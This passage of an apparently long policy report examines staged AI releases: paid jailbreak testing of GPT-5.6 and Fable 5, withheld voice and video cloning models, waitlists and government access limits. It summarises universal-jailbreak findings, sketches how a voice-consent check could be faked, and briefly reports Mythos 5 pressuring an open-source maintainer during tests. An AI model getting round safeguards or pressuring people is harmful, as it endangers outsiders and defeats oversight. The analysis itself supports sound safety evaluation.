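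OpenAI tested its forecasting method by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's past traffic. The simulated rates of problems were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rare problems. OpenAI could not compare its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 with what happened, because it had since changed the method. Past conversations also contain attacks designed for the old model, and attackers will adapt to the new one.

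| What the developer wants to know | What approved use can show | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model misbehaves on its own | Faults that occur at least once in several thousand uses | Simulated tests for rarer or more dangerous faults |
| How often safeguards block harmless work | The rate for approved users, if they have the public safeguards | Reports from other kinds of users |
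| How much defensive work costs | Time and money spent checking and repairing flaws | Figures from smaller organizations |
| Whether safeguards resist determined attackers | Almost nothing | Paid adversarial testing |
| Whether the model causes rare disasters | A loose upper bound | Tests of dangerous capabilities and estimates of attackers' effort |

### Paying people to attack

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues gets its evidence about attackers from people paid to act like them. These testers must be more skilled on average than the novices they represent, with comparable resources and a strong incentive to succeed. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). A separate team tries to get past the identity checks to estimate how long a banned attacker would need to open another account. Where the likely methods are illegal, experts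 estimate this time instead.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had four private organizations spend more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without redesign. Unlike real attackers, these organizations could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers had labelled their attempts. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks. In early testing, its strongest attack completed 10% of the tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack completed none.

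AISI had similar access and found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Honest preview customers would probably have found none of these jailbreaks, even in a million uses.

Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, with hours in place of uses, this result is compatible with up to three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours of similar effort. If 10,000 members of the public each spent one equally productive hour, they could find as many as 30. AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent universal jailbreaks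 completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before they are widely used.

### What the developers reported learning

For the three models in the next table, the developer gave some indication in advance of what would lead to wider release.

| Model | What the developer said beforehand | Evidence it gave on opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Partner findings, or misuse of the 774-million version, could change the plan | Partner studies and no strong evidence of misuse |
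| Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | General release would need new safeguards that reliably prevent misuse | The bug bounty, outside red teams and automated attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General release would follow in the coming weeks | Capability tests, red-teaming and forecasts from past traffic |

None of these statements included a number that outsiders could check later. Anthropic's was the most substantial because the company named a problem that had to be solved, but it did not specify how many hours of attack the safeguards had to withstand or how serious a jailbreak would have to be to delay release. When Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public, it did not cite the partners' use of Mythos Preview as evidence about the safeguards. Its lessons from Glasswing had mainly concerned the bottleneck in checking and patching flaws.

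OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) set out two questions for the preview: whether the safeguards constrained misuse, and whether legitimate users could still do normal work. A small group of trusted partners could help answer the second question but hardly the first. The detailed safeguards chapter in the system card OpenAI published at general release credits changes to red-teamers but mentions no findings from the preview partners. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, citing Axios, reported that the Trump administration agreed to the wider release after additional testing by CAISI.

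OpenAI had already judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release when it announced in September that access for advanced cybersecurity work would go first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. It based that judgment on results such as Astra refusing 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The testers could help reduce the friction OpenAI expected at launch, but its case for release did not depend on them.

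Google's restricted phase for Gemini 4 Argon was also short. On October 13, about two weeks after the restricted launch, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google was opening the model to developers, companies, scientists and consumers. A phase of that length can expose frequent faults and wrongful refusals, but few harms that take months to appear. Solaiman found no standard time frame for staged releases and wrote that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

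Developers could make a restricted phase more informative by publishing their criteria for wider access before it starts. For example, a company could commit to widening access only if safeguards interrupted fewer than 2% of approved users' legitimate sessions and paid testers found no universal jailbreak in 5,000 hours. People could dispute these thresholds, but the company could not choose them after seeing the results.

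### Iterative deployment and its test subjects

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a model cautiously and improving it based on real-world use. The argument for it is that laboratory tests cannot represent every product, workflow or attack. A developer that releases in steps can find faults while the stakes are still fairly low, and the public gets time to adjust. Withholding a model until the evidence is complete also leaves defenders without it in the meantime.

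One objection to limited deployment is that it makes the public the test population. People in a drug trial agree to take part, and an independent board can often stop the trial, but a hospital whose network fails because someone jailbroke a chatbot did not agree to be part of a test.

The strength of the objection depends on who bears the harm and whether the developer can undo it. A programmer whose harmless request is blocked knows at once and can complain, and the developer can adjust the classifier the next day. Iterative deployment works well for faults like this. Someone harmed by an attack may never learn that a model was involved, and improving the safeguards afterwards will not help them. It also matters whether the developer can reverse the release. OpenAI could not recall the published GPT-2 weights, whereas Anthropic suspended Fable 5 within weeks of its launch.

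Starting with approved users partly answers the objection, because there are fewer of them and they have agreed to conditions. Outsiders can still get hurt, and an open-source maintainer nearly was when Mythos 5 pressured them during AISI's tests. The bigger problem is that the more carefully a developer selects its test group, the less it resembles the public, so evidence about real attackers arrives only after general release.

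Clymer and colleagues offer a way to reduce that risk. In their proposal, a red team searches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks after launch, as an attacker would. The developer buys a jailbreak whenever its price falls to what a novice might pay, and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. It must also estimate how much harm could occur over the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and keep that estimate below a threshold set in advance. The month represents the time the developer needs to notice and fix a problem.

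A developer can therefore state a limit on iterative deployment before release. If a month without working safeguards would do too much harm, the developer should not open access to the model. The worked example assumes that attackers need more than two weeks for a serious attempt, which slows the damage after a safeguard fails. That assumption looks weak for hacking, because GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened test network in about five hours. The developer of a similar model would have to find and block a jailbreak within hours, or show that few attackers could use it in the meantime.

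## Voice and video generators kept from the public

OpenAI eventually published every size of GPT-2, but it has been slower to release software that imitates a particular person's voice. Meta and Microsoft have not released some of their own models to the public. The companies mainly feared impersonation, which people can use to commit fraud, help a political campaign or make sexual images of an acquaintance. Comparable products were on sale throughout, so these cases are a good test of how much one company can achieve by withholding a model.

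| System | What it works from | Stated fear | Who had access at first | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox (Meta, June 2023) | Two seconds of speech | Misuse and unintended harm | Nobody outside Meta | No known release |
| Sora (OpenAI, February 2024) | A written description | Misinformation, hateful content | Safety testers and artists | Public from December 2024, closing from April 2026 |
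| Voice Engine (OpenAI, March 2024) | 15 seconds of speech | Impersonation, especially in an election year | A small group of partners | Cloning still limited to eligible customers |
| VASA-1 (Microsoft, April 2024) | One photo and a sound clip | Impersonation | Nobody outside Microsoft | Animates stylized faces in a Microsoft chatbot |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, June 2024) | A short recording | Impersonation, fooling voice identification | Nobody outside Microsoft | No known release |

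### Voicebox and VALL-E 2

Meta's researchers trained Voicebox on more than 50,000 hours of audiobooks in six languages. They hid part of each recording, and the model learned to fill the gap from the surrounding sound and the transcript. It can read new text in the voice from a short clip. It can also replace a few words inside a genuine recording, which is useful to forgers as well as editors. Meta AI published audio samples and a research paper with *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) but withheld the model and code. According to The Stack, Meta wanted to wait until synthetic speech was easier to detect.

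A year later, Microsoft claimed that VALL-E 2 had reached "human parity". In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the term narrowly, to mean that the model's speech scored higher than genuine recordings for clarity, naturalness and resemblance to the speaker on two sets of test recordings. They called the model "purely a research project" and had no plans to turn it into a product or give the public access. They said any real-world version should include a way for speakers to approve the use of their voice and a detector for synthetic speech.

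Withholding these models made research harder. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) could not include VALL-E, the predecessor of VALL-E 2, in the listening tests for *Voicebox* because Microsoft had not released it. They wrote their own version of VALL-E to measure its speed, and it ran faster than the original. Timing a model doesn't require training a good copy, so this is only a hint of how well a rival could reproduce it. Still, Microsoft and Meta, which built Voicebox, both published their methods, and a well-funded team could start from those.

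### Keeping the model and removing the cloning

When OpenAI announced that it was holding back Voice Engine, the public was already using the model with preset voices, which OpenAI made with professional actors. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model had powered ChatGPT's voice feature since September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers since November 2023. OpenAI withheld the option to supply a recording of someone else.

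OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes how partners with access to the company's voice generator used it. The education company Age of Learning used it to read material to children, and HeyGen to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute used a video recorded for a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor. Partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices.

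OpenAI now sells voice cloning as Custom Voices, although its instructions for developers don't mention Voice Engine. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access but still limited it to eligible customers "to ensure safe use". In late October 2026, OpenAI still told developers to contact its sales team to copy a recorded voice, though any API customer could create a voice from a written description. By then, cloning had been restricted for 31 months since the preview.

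Microsoft initially withheld VASA-1, which turns a photo and a sound clip into a video of the person speaking. In April 2024 its researchers had "no plans to release an online demo, API, product" or further technical details until they were certain that people would use it responsibly, as quoted in ETCentric's *Microsoft’s VASA-1 Can Generate Talking Faces in Real Time*. About 18 months later Microsoft put the technology into its chatbot, Copilot, as Gülen (2025) reported in *Microsoft Copilot tests portraits using VASA-1 AI*. Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats* quotes Microsoft confirming that the feature used VASA-1.

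According to Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits*, users choose from 40 faces that Microsoft selected and deliberately made unrealistic. At launch the feature was open to a limited number of adults in Canada, the UK and the US. Users can't supply a photo, so the original worry mostly doesn't arise, though Microsoft did not claim to have become certain about responsible use. This approach is easier than vetting, and it works whenever the danger comes from a particular input. Developers of cyber models can't do the same, because attackers and defenders give the model the same code.

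### Sora and the artists' leak

OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024 with videos up to a minute long. It gave access to safety testers, and to artists and filmmakers for feedback. In November some of the artists published a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos through their access. They objected that OpenAI was using them as unpaid testers and for publicity. OpenAI suspended the early access within hours.

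As in the Mythos Preview breach, outsiders were using the developer's servers, so the developer could shut them out. Vetting would not have picked up the artists' motive, because reviewers look for applicants who might misuse a model, and these artists were angry about the terms. A developer that asks approved users to work for free gives them a non-criminal reason to break the rules.

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers in December 2024. At launch, it limited uploads showing real people, blocked sexual deepfakes and marked videos as artificial. In the autumn of 2025, it added a stronger model and a phone app in which people could put each other into videos. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) reported 100,000 downloads on the first day, although new users needed an invitation. The app alarmed people in Hollywood and elsewhere, according to AP (2026).

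On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. It said it wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the research team would work on simulating the world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). OpenAI scheduled the app to close on April 26 and the API on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. A deal that would have let users put Disney characters in their videos also ended, 9to5Google reported.

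Closing Sora did not remove the videos already in circulation. In *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, Field (2026) reports complaints from civil-society groups that people harmed by the videos had no redress.

### Consent checks, watermarks and detectors

In 2024, OpenAI set two conditions for releasing voice cloning widely. A service should verify that the speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" should block voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI's current instructions describe the first condition in detail.

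1. The speaker records a fixed sentence, agreeing that OpenAI may use their voice to create a synthetic one.
2. The customer uploads that recording and a separate sample of up to 60 seconds.
3. OpenAI rejects the request if the speaker strays from the script or the two voices don't match.

The consent check stops someone who has only a politician's speech or a stranger's holiday video. It is weaker against someone who has another cloning tool, because that tool could produce the consent sentence in the victim's voice. The sentence is public and never changes, so the attacker can prepare it in advance. A random sentence that the speaker had to read within seconds would be harder to fake. OpenAI has not reported how often the check fails. Its instructions tell customers not to imitate named people but don't mention a no-go list, though OpenAI could have one without saying so.

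OpenAI had difficulty setting limits on the use of people's likenesses in its Sora app. It let living people decide who could use theirs but allowed videos of dead public figures. In October 2025 it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones.

A watermark is a signal in a video or recording that identifies it as artificial. OpenAI used watermarks to trace audio made with Voice Engine, and Sora's videos carried a visible one. Websites offering to remove Sora's watermark appeared within days of the app's launch. Hidden watermarks are harder to remove, but they only identify content from companies that add them. A recording without OpenAI's watermark could be genuine or made with another cloning tool.

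Detectors look for unintended traces in a generator's output. Meta AI called its Voicebox detector "highly effective", and the detector distinguished generated speech from original recordings with 100% accuracy. In a harder test, Le and colleagues passed the original recordings through a vocoder, the component that turns a model's description of a sound into audio. Accuracy fell, as the next table shows. Guessing would score about 50%.

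| Share of the speech that Voicebox generated | Accuracy against original recordings | Accuracy against recordings passed through a vocoder |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 70.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 80.9% |
| 90% | 100% | 90.7% |

The detector therefore probably got its perfect scores by recognizing the vocoder. In the 30% case it missed 32% of the altered clips and wrongly flagged about 27% of the genuine ones. Le and colleagues think part of the drop came from averaging the detector's scores over the whole clip, which a better method might avoid. But a forger could plausibly change a few words in a real recording, and the detector was worst at catching that.

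*VASA-1* (Xu, Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft's detector for VASA-1 was right 97.8% of the time. As with the GPT-2 detector, most of its warnings would be false where fakes are rare. If a bank used it on video calls and one call in 1,000 were fake, about 96% of the callers it flagged would be genuine. The bank would also need to detect fakes from other tools, but the 97.8% covers only VASA-1's videos.

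### What withholding achieved

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said he had used software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Entrepreneur reported that investors valued the company at $1.1 billion that month. Two months later OpenAI, whose own cloning tool was not used for the calls, cited this kind of election deception as a reason for caution.

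Early in 2024, before Microsoft announced VASA-1, criminals used a video call with faked colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million.

Restraint could still have reduced harm if the withheld models were much better than what criminals could already get. In Meta's tests, listeners rated on a five-point scale how closely each voice matched the real speaker's. Genuine recordings scored 4.01, Voicebox 3.71 and YourTTS, an earlier system, 3.19. Voicebox closed about 63% of the gap between YourTTS and genuine recordings. VASA-1 also had a large lead over existing tools. On a measure of how far generated video is from real video, where lower is better, it scored 106, while the best of three existing tools scored 210 and genuine video 29.

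How much that matters to a criminal depends on the crime. A grandparent who gets a panicked call over a bad phone line may not notice the difference between 3.19 and 3.71. Someone faking a long video meeting would gain more from VASA-1. Commercial tools were also closing the gap. ETCentric lists Nvidia's Audio2Face and the lip-sync features of Runway and Pika as alternatives, although one reviewer it cites found VASA-1 much more realistic. A version of VASA-1 that Xu and colleagues trained on a tenth of their data still scored 147 on the video measure, so a smaller company could probably have built something better than the existing tools.

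Nobody can measure the effect of these decisions from fraud statistics. Victims may not know that a voice was synthetic, and police reports record the money lost more reliably than the software used. Rising awareness also increases the number of reports. If losses from cloned voices doubled in the two years after OpenAI's preview, the company's restraint might have achieved nothing, or it might have kept losses from tripling. For the same reason, the companies couldn't claim credit if losses fell.

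OpenAI also hoped its preview would act as a warning. It had been demonstrating voice cloning to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, and it urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that the US Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024. The ban came a few weeks after the New Hampshire calls and before the public preview, so the calls are the more likely cause.

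The clearest effect of these restrictions is on misuse of the companies' own tools. As far as is publicly known, criminals have not used Voicebox or VALL-E 2, and OpenAI has kept some control over who clones voices with its tools. That protects the companies' reputations and may spare some victims, but criminals could get voice-cloning tools elsewhere.

### Why the cybersecurity argument does not carry over

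Software makers can use early access to a model to patch their code, but people have no similar way to protect their voices from being cloned. Most of the people at risk are individuals with no security team, and admitting them to a trusted-access program for voice cloning would not make them safer.

Of those defending against fakes, detector makers come closest to needing early access to a generator. Xu and colleagues found that adding VASA-1's videos to the training data clearly improved detectors' ability to recognize other kinds of forgery. But detector makers need only the videos, which a developer can share without giving anyone the model. Banks replacing voice checks need time and a credible warning rather than the model.

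People who have lost their speech gain the most from access, along with translators and teachers. Partners such as hospitals can serve patients without a public release, as the Norman Prince doctors did, but this does not help patients who have no such partner.

Restrictions also stop working sooner for voice and video models, because these can run on much less hardware than the largest AI models. VASA-1 generated video in real time on a desktop computer with one high-end gaming card, and OpenAI described Voice Engine as a small model, whereas Kimi K3 needs far more hardware. Once someone publishes an equivalent voice or video model, ordinary criminals can run it at home. Detection then becomes the main technical defense, and Meta's results suggest it is weakest on lightly edited recordings. Someone who gets a suspicious call is better protected by hanging up and calling the person back on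 a number they already know.

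## Waitlists and research previews that became general products

OpenAI has restricted voice cloning for years, but it opened the better-known GPT-3, DALL·E 2 and ChatGPT to the public much sooner. Companies often launch such products as a "beta" or a "research preview", sometimes with a waitlist that limits how many people can use them. By calling a product a beta or a research preview, a company mainly warns users to expect faults, and it can put off saying whether the product is ready for everyone.

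The terms "beta" and "research preview" have no fixed meaning. OpenAI's "private beta" of 2020 admitted only approved customers. DALL·E 2 kept the "beta" label after OpenAI removed the waitlist, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone* (2022). Anyone could sign up for the ChatGPT "research preview" on its first day. A preview that is open to everyone needs the same safety evidence as any other general release.

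| Product | Limited access began | Waiting ended | Time between | Plan for widening access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | November 2021 | 17 months | Broaden access over time |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | September 2022 | Under six months | Add users faster as confidence in the safety system grew |
| ChatGPT | Never | November 2022 | None | Not needed |
| Bing Chat | February 2023 | Mid-March 2023 | About five weeks | Reach millions of people, beginning within weeks |

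None of these plans named a test that the product had to pass. The waits got shorter, but four different products are too few to show that companies became less careful. Later products could also reuse safeguards that developers had built for earlier ones.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 but offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API. It wanted to be able to cut off customers who misused the model and to earn revenue, and it argued that few organizations could afford to run such large models themselves (OpenAI, 2020). It chose a private beta because it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology.

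OpenAI reviewed developers before letting them experiment with GPT-3, and reviewed each application before it went live. In the second review, it asked who would use the application and how the developer would deal with misuse. It was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

Although access to the beta was restricted, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications by March 2021, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, VentureBeat reported.

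OpenAI (2021) removed the waitlist that November and said its progress on safeguards had made this possible. It had added a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. Any developer in a supported country could then experiment, but finished applications still had to pass the second review. OpenAI banned adult content because its system could not reliably separate harmful from acceptable uses.

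OpenAI also had commercial reasons. Microsoft had just launched a service selling GPT-3 to businesses. Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of products and partnerships, said that "a lot of value can come from getting more developers" to build on the model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Gets a Little Bit More Open* (2021).

The new safeguards had not made GPT-3 harmless. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that it could write text capable of radicalizing people, and a Georgetown University group had used it to write disinformation. OpenAI justified opening access more by its ability to catch misuse. It wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had ended the waitlist after gaining confidence that it could detect and respond to misuse.

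The beta taught OpenAI things it had not learned from research. It had expected political disinformation, but it stopped hundreds of actors for a wider range of misuse, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of GPT-3's answers to make long propaganda articles harder to produce. A pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

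Outsiders could see that OpenAI had learned something, but it did not publish the number of violations or the share it caught, so they could not judge whether misuse was rare enough to justify opening access.

### DALL·E 2

In the spring of 2022, OpenAI first gave 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users access to DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. By May 18, users had made more than 3 million images. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05% of the images people downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. That is fewer than about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 of these images.

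The rate covers only images that users downloaded or shared and that OpenAI's systems caught. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* presented it as a share of all generated images, which OpenAI had not claimed. OpenAI had also picked the first users and asked them not to share photorealistic faces, so the public would probably break the rules more often.

OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist, and hoped to speed up as it gained confidence in its safety system. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people within weeks.

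By then OpenAI had changed several safeguards. DALL·E 2 rejected uploaded photos with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and its filters had become more accurate. OpenAI had also adjusted the system to show a wider range of people when a prompt didn't specify race or gender. It said that images preview users had flagged as biased helped it design and evaluate that change.

On the same day, OpenAI let users sell their images and introduced prices, which helped limit use. NPR (2022) reported that users could make 50 images a day during the preview, a cap meant to reduce the strain on OpenAI's servers. Under the new terms, they got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15.

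OpenAI removed the waitlist for DALL·E on September 28, 2022. It said in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) that learning from real use had improved its safety systems enough to allow this. The announcement did not mention competitors, but VentureBeat pointed out that Midjourney, a rival image generator, had opened to the public in mid-July and that Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download in August.

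The dates suggest that rivals were at most part of the reason. OpenAI announced its million invitations before Stable Diffusion came out and within days of Midjourney's opening, so it had probably planned them before either rival was available. Competition more plausibly influenced the September decision, because by then anyone could use a rival, and a waitlist did little to prevent misuse of image generators in general.

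DALL·E 2 had 1.5 million users making 2 million images a day when the waitlist ended. If the rate of confirmed violations was the same as in May and people shared every image, there would have been up to 300 confirmed violations a day. In November, OpenAI let developers build the generator into their own products. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million users.

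### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview with no waitlist. OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes responded to harmful instructions. The company asked for feedback and offered up to $500 in API credits through a contest. It said that lessons from GPT-3 and its programming model Codex had shaped the safeguards, but gave no measure of how well the safeguards worked.

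OpenAI expected few people to use ChatGPT, so the "research preview" label may have reflected a real belief that it was an experiment. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not know about the launch, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). In a staff betting pool, the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users. ChatGPT reached a million in five days. Because OpenAI did not limit the number of users, it had no small group to learn from before use grew.

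Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI shelved ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialized products. The company changed its mind after those products failed to catch on internally and tools like Stable Diffusion had made AI popular. By this account, the changes before the launch were mainly in the market and in OpenAI's view of its other products. The report is better evidence of competitive pressure than the DALL·E 2 dates because it covers the decision itself.

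Nine weeks after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription that it called a pilot. Subscribers got access "even during peak times", according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), which shows that computing capacity was limiting use.

According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to release their own chatbots, including Google, which released Bard in March 2023. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product.

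### Bing Chat

Microsoft announced its chatbot on February 7, 2023, as a limited preview. Reuters' *How to get Microsoft's new AI-enhanced Bing* (2023) explained that people could move up the waitlist by making Bing their PC's default search engine and installing its phone app. A week later Microsoft said that millions were waiting and that it gave priority to people who used its Edge browser and Bing by default. It said this would "optimize the initial experience", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why you don't have the new Bing with ChatGPT yet*. This rule served Microsoft's marketing, since choosing a search engine is no evidence that someone will use a chatbot responsibly.

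The preview did expose a safety problem. The chatbot behaved so erratically that Microsoft had to make major changes. Less than a week after those changes, Microsoft extended the preview to its phone apps (Associated Press, 2023), though people still had to join the waitlist. That left little time to find out whether the changes worked outside the first group.

By mid-March, new applicants got into Bing Chat immediately, although Microsoft had not officially ended the waitlist, according to Digital Trends. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat ran on it. *Microsoft rolls Bing Chat out to a wider audience* (Morris, 2023) reported that Microsoft required people to use its own browser until July, when it opened the chatbot to other browsers.

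### Operator and the usual steps to a product

OpenAI used the "research preview" label again in January 2025 for Operator, an agent that used a web browser to do tasks like booking and shopping. Such an agent's mistakes can cost the user money, which was a good reason to start small. OpenAI limited Operator to American subscribers paying $200 a month, which reduced the number of users but did not screen them by what they planned to do with it. In July it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, a more capable product that it also offered on cheaper plans. The preview ended because OpenAI replaced Operator, and the evidence from Operator applied only partly to the new agent.

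Most of these products went through some version of the same steps.

1. The company admits a small group and explains that it cannot foresee every use.
2. It admits more people from a waitlist at a pace it chooses.
3. It starts charging, or lets customers make money from what they produce.
4. It drops the waitlist and credits better safeguards. The "beta" label may stay.
5. It lets other companies build the model into their products.

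The order of the steps varies. GPT-3 was a tool for developers from the start, while ChatGPT skipped the first two steps. OpenAI began charging for DALL·E 2 ten weeks before it ended the waitlist. VentureBeat reported at launch that GPT-3's beta would be free only for the first two months. Once customers are paying, withdrawing a product costs the company revenue and disrupts other people's businesses, so withdrawal requires stronger evidence of harm.

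No company withdrew its product because of what it learned from these previews. By contrast, Meta put a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, online in November 2022 and took it down about three days later. Users had shown that it produced convincing but false scientific text. Taking down the demonstration was easier because Galactica had no paying customers. The model itself stayed available for download.

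### Telling rationing from risk management

Some waitlists exist because a company has too few computers, and others because it worries about what users might do. The company's public statements usually suggest which reason matters more.

| What to check | Sign of rationing | Sign of risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in first | Paying customers, or users of the company's other products, as with Bing | People whose plans the company has reviewed, as with GPT-3 |
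| What the limits apply to | Amount of use, such as DALL·E 2's 50 images a day | Kinds of use, such as GPT-3's ban on adult content |
| Whether money gets round them | Yes, as with ChatGPT Plus at busy times | No |
| What remains after opening | Prices and usage caps | Reviews, filters and monitoring |

By these signs, GPT-3's waitlist was mainly about risk. Bing's was about capacity and winning users for Microsoft's other products. DALL·E 2's was about both risk and capacity, since OpenAI limited image generation to protect its servers and tied the pace of admission to its confidence in the safeguards.

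A single limit can serve more than one purpose. OpenAI introduced rate limits on GPT-3 to curb spam and misleading content, then found that they also helped customers control their spending. Companies also have an incentive to describe a shortage of computers as caution, because caution sounds better. A company's stated reason for limiting access is therefore weaker evidence of its actual reason than its admission rules are.

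Safety figures published at each step would be even better evidence. OpenAI gave a violation rate for DALL·E 2 in May 2022, when it was about to admit 1,000 people a week. In July and September it announced user numbers and new safeguards but did not update the rate, so outsiders could not tell whether violations had become more or less common as DALL·E 2 grew to 1.5 million users.

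## Access limited to governments and to customers they approve

Microsoft and OpenAI decided for themselves when to end their waitlists, but in June 2026 the US government intervened in two developers' decisions about access. Anthropic took a public model offline in response to an order from the Commerce Department, and OpenAI offered its next model only to customers officials had approved, at the administration's request.

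A government can be the customer for a model, its tester, or the gatekeeper who decides which other people may use it.

| Role | Examples | Who decides on access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Gov, ChatGPT Gov | The developer and the agency, by contract | A related model with ordinary safeguards |
| Tester | The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The developer, which volunteers the model | The same model later, perhaps with fixes |
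| Gatekeeper | The June 2026 limits on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | The government, alone or with the developer | Nothing until the government agrees |

### Models built for government use

Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025 for US agencies that handle classified material. The company said the model refused less often when working with such material, which makes it a kind of unlocked version. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI announced in January 2025, differs from ordinary ChatGPT mainly in where it runs. Agencies host it in their own Microsoft cloud accounts, so they control the security.

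Government-only access can still cover a large group. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini, to roughly three million military staff, civilian employees and contractors. OpenAI's Daybreak program has thousands of members.

The developer and the agency also have to agree on how the model may be used. News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon argued that a private company cannot dictate how the government uses technology in a security emergency. When the talks broke down, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, a label it usually reserves for contractors tied to foreign adversaries.

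Anthropic sued the Defense Department and other agencies, calling the campaign unlawful retaliation for its stance on safety. In April a federal appeals court refused to pause the designation, although another judge had blocked a wider ban on government use of Claude.

The Pentagon's argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government and did not elect Anthropic's board. But "lawful" is a weak limit where lawmakers did not anticipate the technology. American agencies can legally buy commercial data about people's movements and purchases, and a capable model could combine it into profiles that once took a team of analysts to produce. "All lawful purposes" also covers too many uses for any developer to address in a safety case.

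### Testing before release

Government testing involves far fewer people than government use. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A day earlier, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan to make the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview prompted much of the concern behind these steps.

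Testers can find faults that the developer missed, but they can't normally stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though AISI had kept finding universal jailbreaks. A testing body's main leverage is publicity. The US government gave up some of that leverage when officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. During the pause, customers hear about the tests only from the company selling the model.

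### The executive order of June 2

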